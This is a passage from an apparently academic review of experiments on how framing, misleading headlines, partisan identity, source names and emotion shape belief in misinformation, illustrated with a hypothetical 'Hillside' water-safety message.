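Framing also affects moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms. The effect was d = 0.50 in experiments that showed the two versions to different people. They also found evidence of publication bias (studies that find an effect are more likely to be published), so the true effect is probably smaller.

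### What readers take the words to mean

Prospect theory assumes that "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" mean the same thing to the reader. The psychologist David Mandel doubted this. If people read the statements as "at least 200 will be saved" and "at least 400 will die", the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, so it would be sensible to choose it in the first and reject it in the second.

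Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the certain option when it was described in terms of lives saved and 26% when it was described in terms of deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people in each group the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.293).

Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" added. Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years, and in two recent years 63% of 250 students chose to save 200 lives for certain, while 25% chose to let 400 people die. Mandel welcomed the replication but disputed parts of it in a reply. The evidence suggests that "at least" readings are not the main cause of the framing effect, though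 they could contribute a little.

A different change of wording does remove the effect. The original gamble states both possible results, including the one in which nothing changes, such as "a two-in-three chance that nobody will be saved". Kühberger and Tanner (2010) left out one half of the gamble or the other and asked 558 people about four environmental problems, among them contaminated water and a disease of fish. These are the shares who chose the gamble:

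| What the description of the gamble included | Outcomes described as gains | Outcomes described as losses |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 30% | 61% |
| Only the result with a gain or a loss | 52% | 48% |
| Only the result with no gain or no loss | 23% | 78% |

The framing effect vanished when people read only that there was a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, or a two-in-three chance of losing everyone. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) registered their plans in advance and confirmed the main findings with 1,119 participants in China. The pattern also held in two further studies that varied the probabilities and made one option better than the other on average.

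This is a problem for prospect theory. The missing half has a value of zero, so leaving it out should change nothing. A rival account, fuzzy-trace theory, predicts the result. In this theory, people reason with the rough gist of a description, such as "some" or "none", and use the numbers only if the gist does not settle the choice. In the full version about lives saved, the choice is between saving some people for certain and a gamble that saves some or none, so the certain option looks better. In the full version about deaths, the choice is between some people dying for certain and a gamble in which some die or nobody dies, so the gamble looks better. Without "none" and "nobody", both options have the same gist, so neither looks better.

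So the formula in the table above reproduces the classic result, but probably does not describe how people think. The order in which thoughts come to mind seems to matter too. According to query theory, a description leads people to think first of reasons that favour one option, and those reasons crowd out later ones. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that changing the order of people's thoughts reduced the effect of the description from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39.

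Disinformation can mislead through what it leaves unstated as well as through its choice of words. People fill in the missing part themselves, or don't think of it.

### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

The descriptions in the disease problem are equivalence frames, because you can get from one to the other by subtraction. Tversky and Kahneman give another example, from unpublished work by Slovic and two colleagues, about a hypothetical vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine better when the researchers described it as fully effective against one of two equally common strains than when they described it as effective in half of all cases.

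Disinformation rarely takes such a pure form. Most of what politicians, journalists and campaigners call framing is emphasis framing. In a 1997 experiment, Thomas Nelson and two colleagues showed people one of two television news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Viewers of the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold rallies.

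That is a framing effect, but it is hard to call a bias. Free speech and public order both matter to the decision, and a viewer who hears about one of them has learned or remembered something relevant. Suppose one leaflet about a new housing estate describes homes for young families and another describes the loss of a meadow. Someone who would support the estate after reading the first leaflet but oppose it after reading the second has not broken any rule of logic, because the leaflets contain different information.

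Audiences can also learn from what a speaker chooses to emphasize. If a doctor dwells on one side effect of a drug, a patient may reasonably infer that it is serious. In a working paper subtitled *How Information More than Emphasis Changes Opinions*, the political scientists Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argue that much of the effect attributed to emphasis comes from information.

Emphasis becomes deceptive when a sender knowingly leaves out a fact that would change the reader's conclusion. The Hillside message does this by omitting that the failed tests measured colour. A reader who begins to distrust the water because of the message is responding reasonably to the evidence given, but has still been deceived. Researchers who measure only how much opinions change cannot distinguish this reader from one who has learned something true and useful.

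The two kinds of frame also call for different defences. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on how language frames issues and concluded that its effects are powerful but not inevitable, since people can always reframe an issue for themselves. For an equivalence frame this takes a little arithmetic, but a Hillside parent would need another source to learn that the tests were about colour.

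Most research on misinformation measures judgements of whether a statement is true rather than choices between programmes. Thomas Koch and Christina Peter (2017) found that equivalence frames can affect these judgements too: people rated political statements as truer when they were worded negatively than when the same content was worded positively. Negative wording may seem more candid because readers expect politicians to put things favourably.

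### Competing frames

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects in the more realistic studies where people saw competing frames. They conclude that politicians can influence citizens by framing issues, but that this power is limited.

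The near-absence of an effect on behaviour fits the general pattern for misinformation, which also affects action less than belief. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 5,772 participants, supports the result for emotions. Messages about potential gains raised positive emotions (d = 0.31), and messages about potential losses raised negative ones (d = 0.22).

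The smaller effects under competition matter most for judging how dangerous framing is. Most early experiments gave each person only one side of an issue, which is more like living under a censored press than following an open election. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when people hear both sides. One issue was a proposal to limit a city's growth. They first asked other people how persuasive various arguments were, to identify strong and weak frames on each side. For example, preserving open space was a strong frame in favour, and economic cost was a strong frame against.

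People then read different combinations of frames. Equally strong opposing frames roughly cancelled each other out. When a strong frame was paired with an opposing weak one, the strong frame had more influence, and the weak one sometimes pushed people further from the position it supported. Overall, a frame's strength mattered more than how often people read it, and repeating a weak frame did not make up for its weakness.

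This is good news for open debate, but a strong frame in these experiments need not be accurate or fair. Chong and Druckman measured strength by asking what people found persuasive, and a vivid symbol or a popular endorsement can make a frame persuasive. Competition protects people from one-sided messages if someone supplies a persuasive answer and the same people hear it.

The timing of a reply also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman compared opposing messages received together with opposing messages received days or weeks apart. Messages received together neutralised each other, as before. When they arrived apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to hold on to it. A misleading claim released just before a vote therefore has an advantage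 over the same claim released a month earlier, even if the reply is equally good.

### Headlines that mislead with true words

A headline is an emphasis frame that many people read without the article. Even those who read the article may keep the impression the headline gave them, as Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014).

In one experiment, participants read the same article, which reported that the burglary rate had risen by 0.2% over the past year but fallen by 10% over the past decade. Some saw a headline about the rise and others saw one about the decline, and both headlines were accurate. Participants better remembered the details that matched their headline, although they still drew sound conclusions about burglary. Headlines distorted readers' judgement more when they ran above an opinion piece. When a headline suggested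 that genetically modified food was dangerous, readers predicted higher public-health costs than the evidence in the article justified.

In a second experiment, each article had a photograph of one person in the story, who was not always the person in the headline. When the headline was about a criminal and the photograph showed someone else, readers still formed a worse impression of the face.

Ecker and colleagues give two reasons for these effects. The headline shapes how people interpret what follows, and readers find it hard to revise an impression once they have formed it. A correction in the tenth paragraph may come too late, or readers may never reach it. Such headlines also matter outside the laboratory, since true but misleading stories about vaccines reached very large audiences on Facebook.

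A headline might also affect what people look for next. Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025), in *The Power of Framing*, tested this with 600 Americans, who each made six news searches on a page resembling Google News. After each search, the page showed three headlines and the participant picked one to read. A control group saw the top three results. For the other five groups, the researchers used a language model to sort the top 50 results by type and showed each group only one type, such as headlines about conflict, political strategy or one person's experience.

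The headlines influenced the next search. The researchers scored how similar in meaning each new query was to the participant's previous query and to the headline the participant had just chosen. They attribute about 65% of the direction of a new query to the previous query and 35% to the headline. The new queries were slightly closer in meaning to the real headlines than to randomly shuffled ones, by 0.036 on a scale where 1 means identical.

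The type of headline mattered less. People who saw headlines about conflict or strategy wrote next queries that strayed further from the headline they had chosen. Those who saw conflict headlines also tended to search for things that brought up more conflict, an increase of 8.9 percentage points over the control group. That result (p = 0.015) would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and no other type of headline showed a clear effect on this measure. Conflict headlines did not make people's queries more emotional, and the influence did not build up over the six searches.

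Poudel and colleagues call many of their effects small. They measured search terms, not beliefs, and did not set out to show misleading headlines. Their experiment adds a possible second stage to the process Ecker and colleagues describe. After reading a misleading headline, a parent might search for "burglary rise" when "burglary rate" would have given a fairer picture, and the results would then seem to confirm the headline.

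### From one sitting to a long campaign

Nearly all of these experiments measure the effect of one message, or a few, within minutes. Their results do not transfer easily to disinformation campaigns, which may last for years and reach people through friends, newspapers and politicians as well as directly.

Framing effects may fade or accumulate. In *Getting Real* (2011), Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese questioned people again a day, a week and two weeks after they had read a framed news story, and some of the effect remained. But reading one story and being questioned two weeks later is very different from reading similar stories for two years. The search experiment, which found no accumulation, covered only a few minutes.

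What people heard before an experiment can also affect its results. By the autumn of 2020, Gaines's respondents had spent months hearing arguments about restrictions and deaths. If one more message has little effect on such people, the experiment cannot show whether the campaign was weak or had already influenced them.

Participants read what the researcher gives them, while in ordinary life they choose their sources and ignore most messages, so experiments would overstate the effect of a campaign. But a campaign can also change which subjects people talk about, what their friends believe and which words journalists use. These changes reach everyone, including people who never saw the original messages, so an experiment that compares individuals within the same society misses them and would understate the effect. Researchers cannot solve this problem by randomly assigning half of a country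 to live without the campaign.

Gaines suggests looking for framing effects in records of how the public reacted to real policies, but admits this would be difficult. Daniel Hopkins (2018) tried something similar with the American health-care debate of 2009 and 2010, when opponents of the reform spread the false claim that it would create "death panels" to decide who received treatment. Hopkins judged the influence of politicians' rhetoric to be "limited but real".

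## Experiments on group identity and sources

The politicians who warned Americans about "death panels" were mostly Republicans, so a Republican voter could believe them out of either loyalty or trust. Experimenters can separate the two by randomly assigning each person to a side.

### Team Spain and Team Greece

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, used a sham personality test, similar to BuzzFeed quizzes, that appeared to match people to Team Spain or Team Greece. The researchers had assigned the teams at random, leaving some people without one. Everyone then judged whether a series of statements was true. Some statements favoured Spain, such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece", and others favoured Greece.

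Two experiments with 1,411 American online workers tested whether differences in knowledge are the only cause of partisan bias, using random teams that, unlike Democrats and Republicans, have no history of reading different news. Although the teams did not differ in prior knowledge, people set a lower threshold for accepting statements that favoured their own team's country than for accepting statements that favoured the other team's.

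Thaler had found a similar bias with real parties by asking questions on which each person considered both answers equally likely. The two designs remove differences in knowledge in different ways, so neither result is likely to be an artefact of its method.

It is harder to judge how much a few minutes on Team Spain resemble a lifetime as a Democrat. Kahan attributes partisan bias to the risk of losing friends by disagreeing with one's group, but members of Team Spain have no such friendships to lose. That leaves a wish for one's own side to look good, or perhaps a warm feeling towards Spain that makes good news about it seem more likely. The second possibility is closer to the theory that people treat feelings as evidence. If such a weak tie can shift people's thresholds, a real one might shift them much further.

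But the effect may also be smaller in politics. Few Americans know how many Nobel Prizes Greece has won, and they lose nothing by answering wrongly, so a slight preference could sway their guess. People may have firmer knowledge of their own country's politics. Some participants may also have guessed what the team labels were for and played along. The experiments show that group membership alone can cause the bias, but not how much of the gap between real Democrats and Republicans it explains.

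Researchers cannot assign people to real parties, but they can vary conditions that affect party loyalty. In an experiment with about 1,200 people in Ghana, drawing attention to party identity increased bias in judging both political and non-political information. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports two experiments with 6,020 people in which partisans responded to evidence, though hostility between the parties weakened the response.

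In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs*, Hubeny points out that Team Spain and Team Greece disagreed even though they had the same information, on average. This runs against the common assumption that partisans would agree if they were all equally informed.

### Learning whom to trust

People may also favour their own group because they expect it to be more reliable. If so, they should stop favouring it when it turns out to be unreliable. Lois, Tsakas and Riedl (2023) tested this in *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions*. In each of many rounds, Democrats and Republicans estimated the answer to a question, received information from a member of one of the parties, and could then revise their estimate. They also received evidence that let them gradually learn which sources were reliable.

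*Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), the later version of this work, reports three such experiments. At first, participants relied more on sources from their own party, especially if they felt strongly hostile to the other party. With experience, this bias shrank, and in some cases reversed, as people came to rely on whichever sources were reliable.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a Hillside parent hears regularly from the water company and from a residents' campaign to which she belongs. She assumes that a source is either good, and right 90% of the time, or useless, and right half the time. She is 80% sure that the campaign is good but only 40% sure about the company. She then checks four claims from each and finds that the company was right four times and the campaign twice. Her new estimates of the chance that each source is good are:

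Campaign: (0.8 × 0.9² × 0.1²) / (0.8 × 0.9² × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.5⁴) = 34%

Company: (0.4 × 0.9⁴) / (0.4 × 0.9⁴ + 0.6 × 0.5⁴) = 87%

Four checks are enough to reverse a parent's strong preference for her own side. A parent protecting her identity would find excuses for the campaign's two errors, and her trust would fall more slowly.

In the experiments, participants learned equally well whether or not the questions were political and whether or not they earned money for accuracy. The researchers conclude that people already wanted to be accurate. Participants learned less well when the reliability of the sources was less certain. Such uncertainty is normal outside the laboratory, where people rarely find out which rumours were true.

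People may accept a correction to a story and still trust the outlet that published it. In the two experiments of *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments*, 735 people judged political headlines from one reliable and one unreliable source, saw a fact-check of each headline, and judged it again. They revised their beliefs about the headlines nearly as Bayes' rule requires, though less closely when the content was politically charged. Their trust in the sources changed less readily, particularly when the sources were partisan or the fact-check went against their politics.

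This conflicts with *Facts Over Partisanship*, where party labels did not slow learning. One possible reason is that a fact-check also has a source, which partisans may distrust.

People can give liars too much credit even when they have no political or other loyalty to them. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, participants chose repeatedly between two slot machines. Their only feedback on whether they had won came from computer-programmed agents, some of which lied more often than others. Participants learned more from the more truthful agents, as they should, but in one of the two experiments they also learned from agents whose reports were worthless and should have had no influence.

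### Leaders' positions and opposing arguments

A party leader's view is one of the strongest identity cues in politics. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether this cue makes supporters less receptive to opposing arguments. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans, either Republicans who had voted for Donald Trump or Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden, about 24 policy issues. Before giving an opinion on a seven-point scale, people saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither.

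On one issue, Republicans learned that Trump supported waterboarding terrorism suspects, read an argument that torture rarely produces reliable intelligence, or saw both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average support is 5.0 among people who see neither, 5.6 among those who see only Trump's position, and 4.7 among those who see only the argument. If people treat the two as separate pieces of evidence, the argument should still lower support by 0.3 among those who see both, to about 5.3. If loyalty makes them dismiss the argument, support should stay near 5.6.

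In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), leaders' positions influenced opinions, often more strongly than arguments did. But the 48 arguments persuaded people about as much when they knew a leader disagreed with the arguments as when they did not know the leader's view. This pattern held across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results and found that they held up under several further checks.

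Rand and his co-authors conclude that party cues work because they contain useful information. A busy Democrat who agrees with Biden on most things can reasonably expect to agree with him on a new tariff. But the result does not fully establish this, because it shows only that loyalty did not block the arguments. Either information or loyalty could have given the leader's position its own effect. Someone could give full weight to the case against waterboarding and still rate their support a few tenths of a point higher out of loyalty to Trump.

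The survey has two other limits as evidence about disinformation. It measured opinions about policies, not judgements of whether a claim was true. It also presented leaders' positions without supporting arguments, whereas partisan media give their audiences justifications and talking points, according to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023).

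If party cues mostly stand in for missing knowledge, they should matter less to people who know more. Consistent with this, Tappin and Mckay found in two large experiments with American adults that facts about a policy weakened the influence of party cues but extra mental effort did not. The result for effort makes sense, because someone who knows only which party supports a bill has nothing else to think about, however hard they try.

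The effect of the facts varied by issue. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), the effect may arise because some people use policy details to judge the policy on its merits, while others look in them for new clues about what people like them ought to support. The second group would still be following identity cues, but subtler ones.

Other experiments have found conditions under which voters follow their party less. In three survey experiments in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison told people that their party had adopted a position because interest groups and donors had lobbied for it, and the party's endorsement lost much of its influence. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* found that party cues were less likely to change people's positions on issues they had earlier rated as important. Both findings suggest that people treat an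 endorsement as advice and discount it when the party seems to have another motive or when they already have their own view.

Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger*, played people pro-immigrant and anti-immigrant speeches by Barack Obama and Trump, and compared them with an actor's recordings of the same words. Hearing the president's own voice had an additional effect only when he gave an unexpected message to supporters of his own party. They interpret this as supporters following their leader to a new position.

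Sharing a party with a messenger can also affect people's trust in the messenger much more than their opinion on the issue. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Americans read about proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party about 1.0 point out of 10 more than one from the other party, and Democrats about 1.3 points more. Support for the technology was only about 0.4 points higher in both parties when the messenger shared the reader's party.

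### Paying people to be accurate

Van Bavel and Pereira's model implies that partisan bias should shrink when people are rewarded for accuracy. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, researchers offered some participants up to a dollar for correctly judging whether 16 political headlines were true. Half of the headlines were true, and the true and false headlines were each split evenly between those that suited Democrats and those that suited Republicans.

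In the first experiment, unpaid participants judged 10.4 headlines correctly on average, and paid participants judged 11.0 correctly. Partisan bias, measured as the number of congenial headlines a person accepted minus the number of uncongenial ones, was 31% lower among paid participants, at 1.3 headlines compared with 1.9. The improvements were similar in the other three experiments.

Nearly all of the change came from true headlines that favoured the other party. Unpaid participants accepted 38% of these and paid participants 52%. In pooled data from the four experiments, payment raised belief in all eight true headlines but lowered belief in none of the eight false ones. In these experiments, the motive to be accurate made people more likely to believe real news that favoured the other party, but no better at recognising fabricated news.

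The second experiment also paid some people to predict which articles their own party would like, a reward similar to "likes" on social media. These people were more willing to share news that suited their party, whether true or false. The evidence that they became worse at telling true news from false is weaker. The task reduced this ability across the experiment's four groups, but people who did only that task were not significantly worse than the unpaid group (p = 0.24).

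Paying participants for correct answers might change what they believe or only what they are willing to say. Unpaid participants may call a flattering story true while knowing that it is false, which researchers call cheerleading. Paid participants may report what they expect fact-checkers to think, whatever they believe themselves.

In the fourth experiment, some participants received no money but read a short text about how much people value accuracy and learned that they would get feedback on their answers. They accepted 44% of the true headlines that favoured the other party, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% among paid participants. So the effect does not require money. Few participants admitted to giving answers they did not believe in order to earn money, but the promise of feedback, like money, could have encouraged people to guess the official answer.

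Other research suggests that much partisan disagreement is sincere. Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, describes a study that concluded that Democrats and Republicans mostly believe their differing answers to factual questions, partly because they seek out slanted news. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* found that rewarding accuracy did little to change partisan belief in false claims that people had not met before. Incentives probably work better with familiar headlines because a reader who half remembers the truth can use it when offered a dollar, while a reader who has never met the claim has nothing to remember and may sincerely settle the doubt in favour of their own side.

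Paying participants also helps researchers measure how much of the difference between political groups comes from motivation. Unpaid conservatives judged 9.3 of the 16 headlines correctly, and unpaid liberals 10.9. Paid conservatives judged 10.1 correctly, which closes about half of the gap with unpaid liberals. Liberals also improved when paid, though by less, so the gap shrinks less when both groups are paid.

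### Source names and signs of agreement

In *Processing political misinformation* (2017), Swire, Berinsky and colleagues showed Americans true and false statements Donald Trump had made, with or without his name, to measure how much the name changed belief. According to PsyPost's *Study shows information sources affect voters*, Republicans rated their belief in the false statements at about 4.5 out of 10 without his name and about 6 with it. His name also made Democrats doubt the true statements, which they rated at about 7 without it and about 6 with it.

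After an explanation of which statements were true, participants from both parties changed their beliefs considerably. A correction from a Republican reduced belief in the false statements more than one from a Democrat or a non-partisan source, but the source accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the answers. Participants' party and their support for Trump mattered far more.

Five experiments with 20,477 people tested which features of a source or post make misinformation seem reliable. In one, 790 liberal and conservative Americans judged false headlines from invented news outlets, so nobody could have learned from experience to trust them. The researchers described each outlet as liberal or conservative, and as high or low in credibility.

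The outlet's credibility mattered most. On average, readers rated the reliability of false headlines at 3.9 when they came from credible outlets and 2.4 when they came from outlets that were not credible. Sharing the reader's politics raised the rating by 0.75 if the outlet was credible, but by only 0.23 if it was not, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

In that experiment, however, the researchers told participants how credible each outlet was. Ordinary readers have to judge credibility themselves, and if they think their own side's outlets are more credible, identity can influence belief through those judgments. Another of the five experiments used real American outlets and gave no credibility scores. Readers rated false headlines as more reliable when the outlet shared their politics, but they found headlines from the other side's outlets no less believable than headlines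 with no outlet named.

The same research casts doubt on Pennycook and Rand's conclusion that "likes" increase belief. Among 7,788 visitors to an online game about misinformation, false headlines with thousands of likes and shares seemed no more reliable than those with fewer than ten, and both seemed less reliable than headlines without numbers. The researchers suggest that the numbers may have reminded people that they were looking at social media. Visitors to the game may also be warier than most people. Another experiment with 628 people found no significant differences.

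Clearer signs of agreement did matter. Participants rated false headlines as more reliable when they learned that most earlier participants had believed them (2.8, against 2.3 in the control group). Comments from worried readers had no clear effect on the full sample, though they increased belief among people who passed an attention check. The researchers think signs of agreement work when they change a reader's impression of what the wider public believes. A count of likes does not show whether people believed a story or just enjoyed it. The 4,000 shares in the Hillside message may therefore be less persuasive than the sender hopes, unless parents assume that 4,000 neighbours believe it.

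A source can be more persuasive when its claim goes against its usual leaning, as *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* found in two studies of political sources. Suppose a Hillside parent thinks the water is 50% likely to be safe. The company's engineer might call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 60% of the time if it were not, so the engineer's assurance should raise the parent's estimate only to 61%. The founder of the campaign against the company might call it safe 30% of the time if it were safe and 3% of the time if it were not, so the founder's assurance should raise the estimate to 91%. It is reasonable to find the founder more convincing, but the same reasoning makes an invented defector or a forged confession effective.

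### Borrowing a trusted name

In 2018 a video reporting the start of a nuclear war between Russia and NATO spread on WhatsApp. It showed the BBC's logo and a studio that looked like the BBC's. A company had made the video to test how clients would react to a disaster and labelled it as fiction, but the copies that spread lacked the label. It circulated again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

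*Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) describes this and several cases of deliberately faked news material. Russian agencies cloned the websites of Western news organisations to spread false stories about the war in Ukraine. In 2024, after riots in Britain, a leader of the far-right party Britain First posted a forged screenshot of a *Daily Telegraph* headline, which Elon Musk shared on X. A US campaign for governor ran Facebook advertisements with a newspaper headline that campaign staff had altered.

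In one experiment, 2,580 British WhatsApp users saw messages containing true or false news, with either the BBC's name or no source. The BBC's name made messages more credible. Participants' responses to false messages with the BBC's name were statistically indistinguishable from their responses to true messages. They had learned from experience that the BBC is usually right, but the false messages carried its name without its reporting.

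WhatsApp makes this easy to do and hard to detect. Forwarded messages can lose their origin, and encryption prevents the platform from checking or removing them automatically as a public site can. Vaccari and colleagues also describe an experiment in Colombia and Mexico, in which links to the outlets that had published false stories made the stories seem more credible and increased people's willingness to read and share them. In Hong Kong, attributing a story about the police to an opposition newspaper made no difference overall, but it affected how false the story seemed to people on the other side of the dispute. A source that most people trust influences a wider audience than one trusted by only one side.

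### An accusation from each side

Lyons and Workman (2022), in *Explicit voter fraud conspiracy cues increase belief among co-partisans*, tested equivalent false accusations from a Democrat and a Republican. In November 2021, 2,111 people each read one of five simulated news articles, one of which was about cooking. In the other four, an elected official, either a Democrat in Kentucky or a Republican in New Jersey, pointed out that far fewer voters than in 2004 had left some contests on the ballot blank. Each official appeared in two versions. In one, the official only questioned the drop, and in the other, the official alleged that the opposing party's supporters had benefited from voting machines programmed to switch votes.

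The open accusation persuaded people whose party it favored. Among Democrats, average agreement that Republicans had rigged the machines was 2.59, compared with 1.90 among those who read about cooking, an increase of about 0.6 standard deviations. Among Republicans, average agreement that Democrats were responsible for the change was 3.51, compared with 3.26, an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations. Republicans' baseline agreement was much higher, perhaps because they had already heard a year of claims about fraud in the 2020 election, so their smaller increase does not show that they were less open to such claims. The accusation generally did not change the views of people in the accused party.

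The hint had no effect on either party. That may mean people need a clear accusation, but Lyons and Workman warn that some readers may not have noticed the hint. When they asked people to explain the drop in their own words, before showing them any suggested explanations, only 8% to 10% mentioned fraud, whichever article they had read. People may agree with an accusation on a questionnaire without having adopted it as their own explanation.

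Regardless of party, people who read the accusation also became less confident that elections were fair and secure, even if they rejected it. Their satisfaction with democracy and willingness to donate to election security did not change. Someone who wants to weaken trust in elections can therefore succeed even with readers who don't believe the story.

### How well each theory fits

Differences in knowledge and trust cannot explain the results for Team Spain and Team Greece, whose members did not differ in either when the experiment began. They explain the experiments on leaders much better, since people in those experiments gave weight to their leader's view, the opposing argument and facts about the policy, and discounted endorsements that seemed bought. Differences in knowledge and trust also account for the influence of a credible invented outlet and a borrowed BBC logo.

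A motive to protect group identity explains the results with random teams and why partisan bias shrank when people were paid for accuracy. It is harder to reconcile with *Facts Over Partisanship*, in which partisans abandoned unreliable allies without being paid. It is also unclear which feeling would drive the motive. Petrova (2026), in *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*, reports that strategies for managing emotions did not narrow the partisan divide over fact-checks, which casts doubt on the popular idea that people reject corrections to avoid the discomfort of being wrong.

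The theory that people think too little fits some results and not others. Effort alone did not reduce the influence of party cues, but those experiments concerned policy opinions, whereas Pennycook and Rand's claim is about telling true news from false. Paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline and became better at that task, as the theory predicts. However, they did not become better at rejecting false headlines, where more thought should have helped most.

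Much of the apparent conflict between the identity-protection and trust explanations may come from differences in what researchers measured. Evidence of identity protection is clearest when people judge isolated facts they cannot check, while evidence of reasonable updating is clearest when they weigh policies or get repeated feedback. Giving Team Spain and Team Greece feedback on their answers after each round would test whether the bias persists once people can find out they were wrong.

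## Experiments on emotion

The sender of the Hillside message wants parents to be afraid as well as loyal. A frightened parent might believe the message more readily, or might notice the capital letters and become suspicious. Experiments offer some support for both possibilities, partly because researchers use "emotion" to mean four different things.

| What varies | In the Hillside case | How researchers study it |
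|---|---|---|
| Mood before reading | The parent is already upset about something at work | Ask people how they feel, or put them in a mood, before showing them headlines |
| Reaction to the message | The message frightens the parent | Ask people how each headline makes them feel, or ask them to control the feeling |
| Emotional wording | The text contains capitals and an accusation | Write calm and emotional versions of the same claim |
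| Reliance on feeling | The parent decides by gut feeling | Tell people to judge by feeling or by reason |

Even specialists conflate different kinds of evidence about emotion. In their statement on health misinformation, van der Linden and colleagues list emotion as one contributor to belief, and cite evidence about emotional wording, emotional reactions and induced emotional states together. *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (Phillips, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier set of experiments as inducing an emotional state, although the experimenters had only told people to rely on their emotions. Relying on emotion is different from being in an emotional state, since people can go by gut feeling while calm or check the facts while furious.

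### What emotional priming means

Some of these experiments use emotional priming, which here means openly arousing a feeling before people judge something. A researcher might ask participants to write about a time they were furious and then show them headlines to judge.

The term is easy to confuse with social priming, the idea that faint cues change people's behaviour without their noticing. In 1996 John Bargh and two colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words linked to old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, timed the walkers with infrared sensors and found no such effect. Several other well-known social priming results have also failed to replicate.

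Emotional priming can work even when people notice it, and researchers can ask participants afterwards whether they felt the intended emotion. But participants may guess what the researcher expects and respond accordingly.

### Mood before reading

In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (2020), Martel, Pennycook and Rand asked 409 online workers how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions at that moment, then had them rate the accuracy of 20 headlines, half of them true. For 16 of the emotions, including pride and fear, people who felt the emotion more strongly believed the false headlines more and were worse at telling them from true ones. Belief in the true headlines hardly varied with emotion. People with the weakest negative emotions rated false headlines about 0.50 points above the bottom of the four-point scale, compared with about 1.45 points for people with the strongest.

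These are correlations, and they might arise because careless participants both report strong emotions and judge headlines badly. Martel and colleagues reply that, if so, participants who reported feeling more "attentive" or "interested" should also have shown worse discernment, but they did not.

*Emotions in misinformation studies* (Lühring, Shetty and colleagues, 2024), a similar study in Austria, did not find the pattern. In December 2021, 422 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true. Neither positive nor negative mood was clearly linked to how well they told true headlines from false ones. Anxious people rated false headlines as slightly more accurate, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

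The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. The Austrian questionnaire asked about the past few days and the American one about the present moment. The Austrian participants were also mostly educated and left-leaning, and only 4.5% were unvaccinated. They found the task easy, rating false headlines 23 out of 100 for accuracy on average and true ones 67. However, Phillips and colleagues found in two of their own experiments that people in a worse mood believed false claims a little more.

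To test whether mood affects how people judge news, Loughnan's master's thesis put 368 UK residents into a happy or a sad mood before they judged reliable and unreliable headlines. The happy mood made people worse at telling the two apart, and the sad mood made them better. This fits an older finding that sad people are more sceptical and happy people more gullible, but it conflicts with the American correlations, in which negative moods went with more belief in false news. A single thesis of this size is weak evidence for a causal claim in either direction.

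### Reactions to the message

A reader's reaction depends on what the reader already thinks of the message. The Austrian participants felt more anger and less joy after false headlines than after true ones. When Lühring and colleagues asked for each reader's first thought, the words that distinguished responses to false headlines from responses to true ones included "nonsense", "bullshit" and "fake". Many readers were angry because they had recognised the headline as false, so the difference in anger doesn't show that false news works by making people angry.

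Anger was highest among the participants who were best and worst at spotting false headlines. Participants who held more misconceptions about COVID-19 were angrier than others after true headlines, and slightly less angry after false ones. The more anxious a false headline made people, the more accurate they thought it was. This could mean that fear makes a claim more believable, or that people have to believe a claim before it frightens them.

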